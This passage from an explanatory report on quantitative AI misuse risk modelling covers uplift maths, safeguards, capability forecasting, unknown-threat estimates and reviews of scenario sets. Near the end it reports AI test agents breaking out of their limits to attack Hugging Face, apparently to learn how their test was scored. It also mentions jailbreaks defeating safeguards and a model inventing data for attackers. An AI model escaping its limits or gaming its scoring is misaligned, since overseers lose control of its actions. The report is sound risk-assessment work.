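added harm = B × [w₁(u₁ − 1) + w₂(u₂ − 1) + … + wₙ(uₙ − 1)]

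B is the yearly harm without AI, each *w* is one type's share of it, and each *u* is the factor by which AI multiplies the harm from that type. Suppose B is $500 billion. Ransomware makes up 20% and rises by half, while fraud makes up 50% and rises by a tenth. Together they add 15%, or $75 billion. Nobody has modelled the remaining 30%. If it doesn't change, the total increase stays at 15%, but if it also rises by half, the total increase is 30%. In this example the unmodelled crimes could account for half of the added harm, so the analyst should report a range that includes them.

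This method needs fewer scenarios, but each one has to be typical of its type in how much AI helps, which is different from being typical in harm. It also misses crimes that do not exist yet, because their share of past losses is zero.

With both methods, scenarios can overlap, as SaferAI's scenarios about selling and buying stolen passwords do. The analyst has to assign any shared loss to one scenario before adding up the losses.

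### How uplift can break a group

A group that gives the correct total harm at the baseline can give the wrong total once AI changes how often its members occur. In the earlier six-scenario example, the team grouped E with F and used their average harm of $3,333 million per event, which gave the correct baseline total of $40 million a year.

Now suppose AI makes F ten times as frequent and leaves E unchanged. F might be an attack that few people could previously carry out, and E one that never required much skill. Harm is again in millions of dollars.

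| | Frequency per year | Harm per event | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.01 | 2,000 | 20 |
| F | 0.02 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Group EF, true values | 0.03 | 7,333 | 220 |
| Group EF, old average harm | 0.03 | 3,333 | 100 |

The team counted the events correctly but undervalued them, because most are now F. It would report that AI adds $60 million a year in losses when the true figure is $180 million. It would also miss that losses above $5 billion now happen about once in 50 years instead of once in 500.

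The old average can also overestimate harm. If AI made E ten times as frequent and F's frequency stayed the same, the old average would give $340 million instead of the true $220 million.

The correct average weights each member's harm *h* by its new frequency, which is the old frequency *f* multiplied by the uplift *u*:

average harm = (f₁u₁h₁ + f₂u₂h₂ + …) ÷ (f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …)

The old average still holds if *u* is the same for every member, because *u* then cancels, or if every member causes the same harm. It can be wrong when AI helps more with the worse attacks, or with the milder ones. Before estimating anything in detail, a team can ask an expert whether AI would help equally with the mildest and the most harmful members of a group. If not, the team should split the group or recalculate the average for each level of AI ability.

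SaferAI's two ransomware scenarios are a realistic case, because the extra gangs mostly attacked small firms. A team that had merged the two scenarios and kept the old average harm would have overestimated the increase in harm by treating some of the extra attacks on small firms as attacks on large companies.

Groups based on bottlenecks can also stop being valid when AI changes which obstacle is greater. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines for gangs without AI, but a smaller one for gangs with the best AI systems of 2025.

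### Estimates for biological risks

Cybercrime is common enough to provide a baseline, but the record of attacks with biological weapons is mostly empty and provides only weak evidence about the risk. If nobody had carried out a certain kind of attack in 30 years, a yearly probability as high as 10% would still be just about compatible with that record at the usual 95% confidence level. An analyst can therefore rule out very high estimates, but cannot tell whether the yearly probability is one in 20 or one in 20,000.

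One response is to make the estimate conditional on the result of a feasible study. Murray and colleagues describe two works from 2025 that do this, one by Righetti and one by Halstead and Righetti. Both works start from a hypothetical result, such as AI raising the share of science and engineering students who can complete a demanding laboratory task by 10 percentage points. They then estimate how much more likely this would make a given disaster, such as an epidemic caused by a lone attacker.

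This separates two questions that people often argue about together. An experiment can test whether AI helps students in a laboratory. Experts have to judge how much such help would raise the chance of an epidemic, because that depends on how many people want to cause one and what else would stop them. If they commit to their answer before the experiment, nobody can adjust it afterwards to make the result look more or less alarming. But the estimate of harm still depends mostly on their judgement, and a precise experiment can't make that judgement more reliable.

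If even that is too ambitious, an analyst can use broad probability bands. Murray and colleagues explain that, in the method by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors multiply the probability that a dangerous ability exists, the probability that someone misuses it, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. They then place the result in one of several bands that span orders of magnitude. This lets them rank scenarios without claiming to know whether a probability is 2% or 3%.

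### Including safeguards

SaferAI's figures assume that every attacker has full access to the AI's abilities. The researchers justify this by pointing out that people can still jailbreak even the most advanced models. But a company that wants to know what its safeguards achieve needs a figure for access. In its simplest form:

risk with safeguards = baseline + a × (risk with full access − baseline)

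Here *a* is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, and the formula assumes that the rest carry on as they did before AI. In the first ransomware example, the baseline was $2 million a year and the risk with AI was $6 million. If a quarter of the gangs get through, the risk is $3 million a year, so the safeguards prevent $3 million of the $4 million that AI would have added.

The difficulty is finding *a*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has worked on an approach that starts from the effort needed to defeat a safeguard. Testers try to get harmful help from a protected model and record how long it takes. An "uplift model" then estimates how many attackers would give up and how much harm the rest would cause. Murray and colleagues mention a related framework by Barrett and colleagues, which combines evidence about threats and safeguards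 into one estimate of risk for a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use).

The effort needed to get past a filter is a better measure than the share of harmful requests it blocks. A filter that stops 99% of requests will barely slow a gang that can send a thousand in an afternoon. The same filter could stop the gang if the company closes an account after three blocked requests. The estimate should also change over time, since *a* can jump from near zero to near one for everybody when someone publishes a working jailbreak.

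### When attackers and defenders adapt

All these calculations use fixed numbers for people's behaviour. In 2008 the US National Research Council criticised the government's bioterrorism risk assessment for doing the same. Terrorists choose their methods partly in response to defences, so fixed probabilities for those choices can mislead.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* made a similar objection to SaferAI's models. If AI makes an attack very profitable, the number of attempts could grow suddenly. If losses rise, firms will spend more on defence, and attackers will run out of the easiest victims. The commenter thinks omitting such large effects matters more than any error in the individual estimates.

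In the fifth scenario, the estimated harm depends heavily on how gangs and firms respond to AI. If AI doubles the gangs' success rate and nothing else changes, the harm doubles from the baseline of $102 million to about $204 million. But each gang member's income also doubles, to around $420,000 before costs. If that attracts twice as many gangs, the harm reaches $408 million. If firms instead respond with better backups and the success rate falls to its old level, the harm returns to $102 million.

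SaferAI's team agreed that the biggest drawback of its models was probably that they were static. The team could link the factors mathematically, so that more profitable attacks led to more attempts, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates could make the result worse.

The commenter suggested asking experts for the total damage directly, since they might allow for such reactions without being told to. The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different attack when asked for a total. A single total also wouldn't show which step AI helps with most. The commenter answered that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they disagree about the model that connects the narrow questions, and the procedure hides that disagreement. The team would like to try both methods on the same scenario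 and use the direct estimate to check the detailed one.

That seems the right test, and a large gap between the two would itself be informative. Until someone runs it, a team can calculate each important scenario three times, with no reaction, with more attackers, and with better defences. Fixed numbers are easiest to defend over a short period and for victims who change slowly, such as small firms without security staff, and hardest to defend for the attacker's choice of target or method, which can change within days.

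A safeguard may also prevent less harm than a single scenario suggests, because attackers adapt. A measure that stopped all the attacks in the fifth scenario would not necessarily save $102 million a year, because the gangs might buy stolen passwords instead and extort the same firms, as in the second scenario. The team should therefore estimate the saving across the whole set, including the scenarios attackers would probably turn to next.

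## Allowing for capabilities not yet known

Estimates of harm go out of date when attackers and defenders adapt or when AI models gain new abilities. A team that finishes its scenarios in spring may find that by autumn criminals can rent a model with abilities that no expert on the panel had considered. Nobody can list all such abilities in advance, but some are easier to foresee than others, so different abilities call for different methods.

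| What the team has not yet seen | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A known capability at a higher level | Models that find simple software flaws start to find ones that take experts months | Forecasts, harder tests and safety margins |
| Known capabilities in a new combination | A model talks a help desk into resetting a password, then searches the network by itself | Scenarios that assume a step succeeds |
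| A capability nobody has described | By definition, none | A reserved place in the analysis, with work attached to it |

### Forecasting the next level

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code that deals with systemic risks, requires companies to forecast their models' capabilities. For each named risk, a company must define capability tiers, including at least one that its current model has not reached. Measure 1.1 requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

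The company must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, so the forecast sets a deadline for building them. Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build and the company sees a 20% chance of reaching the tier within that time. Even if work starts today, there is a 20% chance that the safeguard will be late. It will be nine months late if the company waits to start until a test shows that a model has reached the tier.

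Forecasters usually start from past trends. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the longest cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, counted in the time human experts need for them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks at that rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months.

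Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, which would take 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. By May 2026, a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated at more than eight hours, on every attempt. Both forecasts would have been much too slow, even though six tasks are a small sample and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest cyber model of its time.

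When AISI left out any single model, its February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This showed that the curve fitted existing models well, but the next two, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both substantially exceeded it. AISI does not know whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. A team should therefore use a wider range of growth rates than the past data suggest and allow some probability for a sudden jump.

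CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that companies that have signed the Code met in March 2026 and considered combining their forecasts into a regularly updated view of the whole industry. Pooling could correct for one company's optimism. For misuse, however, the date that matters is when the first company reaches a capability tier, because criminals need access to only one model at that tier, and a simple average doesn't measure the chance of that first arrival. Suppose five companies each estimate a 20% chance of reaching a tier within a year. The average is 20%, but if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets there is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The true figure probably lies between the two, because the companies use similar methods and tend to advance together.

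At their next meeting, in July, the signatories discussed clauses that let a company advance its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the EU's AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A shared forecast makes that restriction more important, because if every company reads that a rival will soon reach the next tier, each has an excuse to relax its own limits.

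### When an indicator tops out

Forecasting new capabilities requires a benchmark on which scores can still rise. SaferAI's researchers looked for "unsaturated" benchmarks, where no model was near the maximum score, so that their estimates would cover abilities beyond those already observed. The highest Cybench score that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites is 60%, for Claude 4.5. Four months after the paper's publication, Anthropic reported a score of 100% for Mythos Preview. Limits in its testing setup meant that Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 puzzles, but the model solved each of those in all ten attempts. Anthropic now considers Cybench too easy to be very informative about the best models.

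SaferAI's risk models turn a benchmark score into an estimate of harm. Once an AI model has solved every Cybench puzzle, later models cannot score higher, so every factor that depends on Cybench stays at its value for a perfect score. The gangs' chance of success could keep rising while the estimate stays the same. A team in this position should treat the last estimate as a rough minimum until experts have made new estimates with a harder test.

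Tests can also make unequal models look alike when scores are close to the maximum. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found this in comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

AISI avoided some of this trouble by building harder tests before the old ones became too easy. One is a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps shows progress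 before any model finishes. If AISI had recorded only complete attacks, every earlier model would have scored zero, and Mythos Preview's success would have looked sudden.

This test is already becoming less useful. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and AISI's second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Neither simulation has active defenders or penalises a model for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has access, but not how it would perform against a bank with a security team. AISI is adding active defences to its new simulations.

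An indicator is easier to replace while it still works. If the best score is around half the maximum, a team can run a harder test on the same models and see which scores on the two tests correspond. Experts can then extend their earlier estimates instead of starting again. One candidate is CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, so the test still separated them in April, but it probably won't for long.

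### Choosing a safety margin

Because forecasts and tests can both be wrong, the EU Code requires companies to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to take account of improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around. The Code also mentions the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. It gives no formula, but a simple one shows how the first two uncertainties combine:

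trigger level = danger level ÷ (growth before the next test × factor by which tests understate ability)

Suppose a team thinks that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete eight-hour cyber tasks. The team tests its models every six months and believes that its tests show only half of what a determined attacker could get from them. The level at which it should add safeguards depends on how fast models improve:

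| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 hours |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 1.7 hours |
| 2 months | 8 times | 30 minutes |

AISI's results suggest that both factors deserve attention. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the April one although its name had not changed, so a company that tests only at each new release can miss an improvement. AISI also limits each task in its main series to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over time. It allows up to 100 million in the network simulations and finds that models would probably do better with more. A gang could use more tokens than these tests allow if it can pay for the extra computing time.

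With a wide margin, safeguards apply to models that are not yet dangerous and hinder honest users for longer. More frequent testing reduces the margin a team needs. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a team that tests yearly would need to set its trigger at about 40 minutes, while one that tests every three months could set it at about 2.6 hours.

### Assuming that a step succeeds

Forecasts usually follow one ability at a time, but an attack may need several. AISI's network simulations use a method that suits combinations of abilities. They start with the attacker already inside the network and measure what a model can do from there. Bank security tests sometimes do the same. Real criminals might spend months getting a password, so if the testers cannot get past one defence in the time available, the staff running the test may give them the password and let them try the next defence.

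An analyst can apply this method on paper by assuming that AI has removed an obstacle in a scenario and asking what obstacles remain. She then does the same with pairs of obstacles. In the earlier example, amateurs make 100 attempts a year to sabotage a power company, and each success causes $500 million in harm. Suppose an amateur has a 1% chance of overcoming each of his three obstacles: understanding the control system, finding a weakness in it and reaching the internal network.

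| Obstacles that AI removes | Chance of success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | $50,000 |
| Any one | 1 in 10,000 | $5 million |
| Any two | 1 in 100 | $500 million |

A team that tests each ability separately will never see the harm rise above $5 million. But a model with two of the abilities would raise it to $500 million, as would two separate tools that each supply one.

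These results are conditional. The $500 million is the expected harm if AI removes two barriers, so the analyst should multiply it by the probability of that happening before adding it to a total. The method is most useful for finding out which barriers a scenario depends on. If AI is likely to remove the first two here, protection depends on the closed network, and the power company has a reason to check who can reach that network even before any model passes a test.

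### Meta's exercises before a model exists

Meta (2025) wrote a similar procedure into the first version of its safety framework. If a model appeared to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between that scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would write new scenarios about them and retest the model. Otherwise, development would stay paused until Meta had adequate safeguards.

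Each of Meta's scenarios covered a step essential to causing a catastrophe. The company reasoned that if its model could not enable that step, nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe. This is true only if attackers cannot get past the step without the model. For example, a test of whether a model can break in through a website gives little evidence about whether it could help a gang that buys a stolen password and needs the model only for the later steps.

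The same framework describes exercises for staff to do before a model is built. They compare the planned model's expected abilities and computing needs with those of existing models. If they expect the model to go well beyond the frontier, they look for new risks, typically in workshops with experts, and design tests for any they find. A company that does this early has its tests ready when the model is built, and can change its plans before spending heavily on training.

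In the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta asks more often whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. This wording suits combinations better because it can include a model that removes one of several obstacles. Meta has also changed the abilities it looks for. Its 2025 example for autonomous cyberattacks was solving complex hacking puzzles as well as a professional, but models have since reached the top of the scale on many such tests. The newer example is running a complete intrusion in a well-defended network without triggering detection.

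These exercises depend on what the participants can imagine. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario and that there may always be "unknown unknowns".

### What other fields did with their placeholders

Health agencies, carmakers and banks all reserve a place in their plans for threats that nobody has described. One objection is that a placeholder guides no action, because nobody can test or fund a defence against a threat nobody has specified. It may even do harm if readers assume that someone has dealt with the problem. Whether the objection holds depends on what these organisations did with the placeholder, and they have all had one long enough to judge.

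In 2018, the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases for research. The name stood for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill. The label achieved little, since most countries were unprepared for Covid-19 two years later. The WHO's 2024 framework for prioritising pathogens makes the idea more concrete. Scientists assessed 28 families of viruses and a core group of bacteria for the framework, which encourages research on whole families through prototype pathogens. A prototype is a member of a family that researchers study closely because much of what they learn should also apply to its relatives. One of those relatives could turn out to be "Pathogen X", the framework's name for the unknown cause of a future epidemic.

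Covid-19 had already shown that research on a related virus can help. Scientists who had worked on MERS, another coronavirus, knew which part of the virus a vaccine should target and how to stabilise it. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March 2020, about nine weeks after researchers published the new virus's genetic sequence. The objection therefore applies to the label but not to the research programme. The programme still has limits, because a vaccine for a virus from an unstudied family would have taken longer.

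Carmakers use ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, for hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly and still mistake a white lorry for the sky. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safer, and they search for unknown ones through varied road tests and simulation. They also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low and keep monitoring cars after they go on sale.

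Engineers can use this placeholder to work out how much testing they need. If a car drives *N* miles without a dangerous failure, the true failure rate per mile is, with 95% confidence, no more than about 3 ÷ *N*. To show that fatal failures happen less than once in 100 million miles, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without one. Driving that far is rarely practical for each new version of the software, which is one reason to use simulation as well.

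The calculation assumes that the test miles resemble ordinary driving. A similar assumption is harder to make for a model, because attackers deliberately look for its weaknesses. The number of users also matters. Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours looking for new dangerous uses of a model and find none. By the same rule, people like them would make at most about three such discoveries per 1,000 hours. A million users who each spend an hour on the same search could still make as many as 3,000, although many would be duplicates.

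The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* describes TIBER-EU as a framework for controlled attacks on financial firms, in which testers imitate the methods of real attackers, using intelligence gathered for the particular firm. Testers may also add a forward-looking scenario, often called Scenario X, built from techniques that experts expect but nobody has yet seen in use. The ECB (2025) offers the framework as guidance for tests that EU law requires.

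Scenario X leads to action because testers carry out a specific attack and the bank can fix the weaknesses they exploit. But once testers have chosen an attack, it is no longer unknown. The test covers one informed guess, so a bank that withstands it learns little about other possible attacks. Its main value may be that it lets testers try an attack with no precedent, which selection by past frequency would have excluded.

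### Placeholders for AI misuse

AI developers already do some of this work. The EU Code requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour instead of working through a fixed list. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers also study how people use their models after release and consult experts from fields outside their current frameworks. At the July meeting of the Code's signatories, the AI Office presented analysis of real use as a complement to pre-release tests. Such monitoring, like Google's records of Gemini misuse, misses anyone who runs a downloaded model.

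Under Meta's framework, a model can reach the "critical" level if it would introduce a new catastrophic risk whose likelihood or severity the company cannot adequately describe or limit with current methods. Meta will then continue development only once it has finished its assessments and has safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because not understanding a risk becomes a reason to stop. However, the rule can apply only if someone notices the new risk. The framework also generally covers only risks with an identifiable path to catastrophe, so a vague but justified worry might never trigger it.

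Another approach is to guard the points that many unlisted scenarios would have to pass through. For loss of control, Meta concentrates on the failure of a few controls, such as the ability to monitor a system while it runs, instead of trying to list every way an uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe. Similarly, anyone who misuses a company's own service needs an account and has to send requests, and anyone who steals the model has to get past the company's security. Better identity checks and theft protection therefore help against attacks that nobody has thought of. So does the ability to restrict or withdraw a model quickly, which the Code lists among its responses to unacceptable risk.

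### The residual category and the Good–Turing estimate

A threat model that adds up risks also needs a number for the scenarios nobody has listed. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" entry provides a place for it but doesn't say how large it should be. Past incidents can give a first estimate through a method that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking, and which Good published in 1953:

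chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ total number of incidents

Suppose a team has sorted records of 200 incidents into types, and 12 of the incidents are the only one of their type. The estimate is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%.

This works because each incident can stand in for the next one. When each is compared with the other 199, 12 of the 200 are of a type that no other incident shares. If the next incident comes from the same mixture of crimes, its type should be new about as often. The method doesn't require guessing how many undiscovered types exist. It relies on the fact that a record with many one-off events probably comes from a world with many more of them.

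The 6% is a rough estimate. If another eight types occurred exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 1% to 11%. The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides incidents into types. Recording the exact software and the victim's postcode would make every incident unique and the estimate 100%, while using a single type called "cybercrime" would make the estimate zero. The types should therefore match the scenario groups in the threat model, so that "new" means an attack that no existing group covers.

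The method estimates the chance that the next *recorded* incident will be of a new kind. This estimate will be too low if people fail to recognise new kinds of attack or file them under familiar headings.

New types may also cause more or less harm than familiar ones. The team can estimate this harm with the same comparison by adding up the losses from the one-off incidents instead of counting them. If all 200 incidents cost $200 million in total, and the twelve one-offs account for $36 million, new types would make up about 6% of future incidents but about 18% of future losses. The 18% is an average from a few events, so it could be far too low if the worst kind of attack hasn't happened yet.

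### Why a jump in capability breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that future incidents come from the same mixture as past ones. A large jump in AI ability changes the mixture. Suppose a new model makes possible several kinds of attack that no criminal could carry out before, and these soon account for a fifth of all incidents. The other four-fifths follow the old pattern, in which 6% are new. The chance that the next incident is of a type missing from the records is then:

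20% + 80% × 6% ≈ 25%

The team's estimate is still 6%, because its 200 records contain no information about the new model. New incidents will also correct the estimate slowly. Suppose five of the first 20 incidents after the jump are each of a different new type. The combined record then has at most 17 one-off incidents out of 220, so the estimate rises only to about 8%.

Counting the recent incidents separately gives a better figure. Five out of 20 is 25%, the correct figure in this example, although with so few cases the 95% range runs from about 9% to 49%. A team can therefore start a new count whenever a much more capable model becomes widely available and compare it with the long-run estimate. If the two clearly differ, the old records are no longer a good guide.

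Even a new count is uninformative until the first incidents have happened. Before then, the team has to rely on forecasts, assumed-success scenarios and judgement, for instance by asking experts what share of losses a new model's unfamiliar uses might cause. The Good–Turing estimate suits periods when attackers' abilities change slowly. Such periods may be short in cyber misuse, since AISI's doubling times are a matter of months.

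Even a rough estimate of the harm from unlisted scenarios can change a decision. The six scenarios in the earlier grouping example had a total expected harm of $116 million a year. If unlisted scenarios account for 18% of all losses, the full figure is 116 ÷ 0.82, or about $141 million, and a developer with a limit of $150 million could still release the model. If experts think a jump in ability has raised the unlisted share to 40%, the figure becomes 116 ÷ 0.6, or about $193 million. The developer would then have to add safeguards, limit access, or find and analyse enough of the missing scenarios to justify a smaller share.

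## Checking a scenario set and deciding when to revise it

Every later estimate depends on the scenario set, and the people who built it will have trouble noticing what they left out. An outside reviewer can find many of its faults without repeating the work.

### Five checks

1. Trace each scenario to the decision it serves. The reviewer asks what the team would do differently if the scenario caused ten times as much harm. If the answer is "nothing", the team could spend the effort on another scenario. It is a worse failure if a capability threshold or a safeguard has no scenario behind it, because nobody can then say what harm it prevents.
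2. Look for empty parts of the scenario space. The reviewer places the scenarios in a grid, as with SaferAI's nine, and reads the team's reason for each empty cell. A missing reason is a failure, and so is a reason that AI could overturn, such as "amateurs lack the skill".
3. Ask a second team to build a set independently. The first set fails if the second team finds a scenario that fits none of the existing groups and is harmful enough to affect the decision.
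4. Vary the grouping. The reviewer changes the weights, or picks a different representative from each group, and recalculates the total. If the total changes a lot, some groups are too broad.
5. See whether the decision changes. The set fails if a reasonable alternative to one of the team's choices would reverse the decision.

The third check needs the most people, but it can also give a rough estimate of how many scenarios both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

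Suppose the first team lists 40 groups of scenarios and the second lists 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's groups. If the teams worked independently, it probably found about 60% of all groups, so there are about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, which leaves about four that neither team found. If only 12 groups were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 100, with 42 still missing.

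The estimate will be too low if both teams start from the same catalogues or ask the same language model for suggestions, because they will tend to miss the same scenarios. It also counts all missing scenarios equally, regardless of severity, although a single catastrophic one can matter more than forty minor ones.

The fifth check shows where more work would be useful. In the earlier six-scenario example, the expected harm was $116 million a year using each group's average harm and $216 million using its worst member. A developer with a limit of $150 million would release the model on the first figure and hold it back on the second. Of the $100 million difference, $80 million comes from the group containing E and F. If the team estimates them separately, the worst-member total falls to $136 million, and the developer can release the model on either figure. With a limit of $250 million, the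 extra estimate would have been unnecessary because both original figures were already below the limit.

### Back-testing on the 2025 espionage campaign

A reviewer can also compare the set with real events. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into the systems of roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

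The closest match among SaferAI's nine scenarios is the ninth, state espionage against a defence contractor. The type of actor and the aim are similar, but most of the targets differ. None of the scenarios covers state espionage against a bank or a chemical company, and the loss from stolen weapon designs is a poor basis for estimating the loss from stolen commercial data.

The campaign also exposes a gap in SaferAI's descriptions of actors, which cover their skill, people and money but not how much of the work they hand over to AI. If people supply only 10% to 20% of the effort, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. In the estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main source of added harm. One campaign doesn't prove those estimates wrong, but it is a good reason to ask human experts the same question.

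Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as login details that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which would reduce the number of operations one team could run. This supports the simulated experts' view that AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

The campaign is a partial match. A reviewer should record it as a reason to add a scenario about state espionage against companies, even though the list already had a state spying scenario.

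This is not a strict test, because SaferAI published its scenarios in December 2025, a month after Anthropic's report. A fair back-test uses a set that the team fixed before the event. DeepMind's seven types of attack predate the campaign, but they are mostly techniques, and a list of techniques can match some part of almost any attack, so a match is only weak evidence that the list is good.

One case is also too few to estimate how often a set misses. A catalogue entry for a later Anthropic report, *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*, lists 37 groups. If a reviewer compared all 37 with a set and every one fitted, the reviewer could be 95% confident that the set misses no more than about 8% of such cases (3 ÷ 37). But, like Google's records of Gemini misuse, the list includes only groups that Anthropic caught using its own models.

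### The Hugging Face intrusion, which had no human attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no person had set out to attack it. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* calls this a "loss-of-control incident". METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

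A grid of amateurs, gangs and state agencies has no row for an AI agent. The simplest fix would be to add one. This has some merit, because an intrusion looks much the same to the victim whoever is behind it, and many of the same defences apply.

But the rest of a misuse model doesn't fit. Its estimate of frequency starts with the number of people who want to cause harm and how often they try. Here the first number is zero, and it is unclear whether 700 cooperating agents made one attempt or 700. The safeguards are different too, since a developer cannot ban its own test from its service. A more natural calculation would be:

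risk = number of runs × chance that agents leave their limits × chance that the intrusion succeeds × harm

The first two terms depend on how the company tests and confines its models. Only the last two resemble terms in a misuse model.

The incident therefore belongs in a model of loss of control, which the EU Code already treats as a separate risk. Adding it to the misuse total would change the meaning of that total, because measures against criminals would no longer reduce all of it. The two models can still share estimates of what an intrusion costs.

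The incident is still evidence about capability that the misuse team should consider, even though it is not an example of misuse. If agents can break into a company without being asked, they may also be able to do so at the request of a criminal with access to a similar model. A person who deliberately releases such agents to cause damage would be committing misuse, so that scenario belongs on the list.

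Harm caused by carelessness is harder to classify. Someone might give an agent a lawful goal, switch off its restrictions to save time, and find that it has broken into a supplier's network. If misuse is defined as deliberate harm, this is an accident, and the misuse and loss-of-control teams may each assume that the other has covered it. A reviewer should ask which team is responsible for each borderline case and treat the lack of one as a failure.

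### How developers' threat modelling scores

Outsiders have reviewed developers' safety frameworks, though not in this much detail. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that companies still failed to meet basic requirements, including transparent threat modelling, independent oversight and measurable thresholds.

The institute updated its grades in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. For that area it uses four indicators, which SaferAI developed:

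- risk identification, including whether a company uses varied methods of threat modelling;
- risk analysis and evaluation, including whether it turns the risk it will tolerate into measurable thresholds;
- risk treatment, meaning its safeguards and its continued monitoring;
- risk governance, meaning who is responsible and who can check their decisions.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
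|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

These grades do not measure how well a company models threats, because experts from a panel of seven each give one grade for the whole area and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. For example, the Future of Life Institute praises Meta for publishing more detail on risk identification and threat modelling, but Meta's framework still gets a C-. The institute asks Meta for measurable thresholds and a way to audit the framework.

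Of the twelve companies that had published frameworks by the end of 2025, only Meta and xAI described concrete threat scenarios or the steps that lead to a harm. None gave probabilities and severities for its scenarios, so outsiders could not repeat the fourth or fifth check.

The institute relies mostly on public documents and says that it cannot verify companies' claims. A developer could therefore score badly despite having excellent private scenarios, or score well by describing a process it doesn't follow. Published promises can also change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the July index found the largest companies had weakened important commitments while their models grew more powerful.

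### When to revise the set

Developers usually revise their policies on a schedule. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists periodic updates and timelines for repeating evaluations among the features that such policies share, and also describes intentions to set out how each update will happen. A schedule ensures that somebody reviews the scenarios even in a quiet year, but a model can improve a great deal between reviews. Naver, a South Korean company, combines a schedule with a trigger by promising to evaluate its models every three months or when their performance rises sixfold.

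Four kinds of event should trigger a revision of a scenario set before the next scheduled date:

| Event | What may now be wrong | What to redo first |
|---|---|---|
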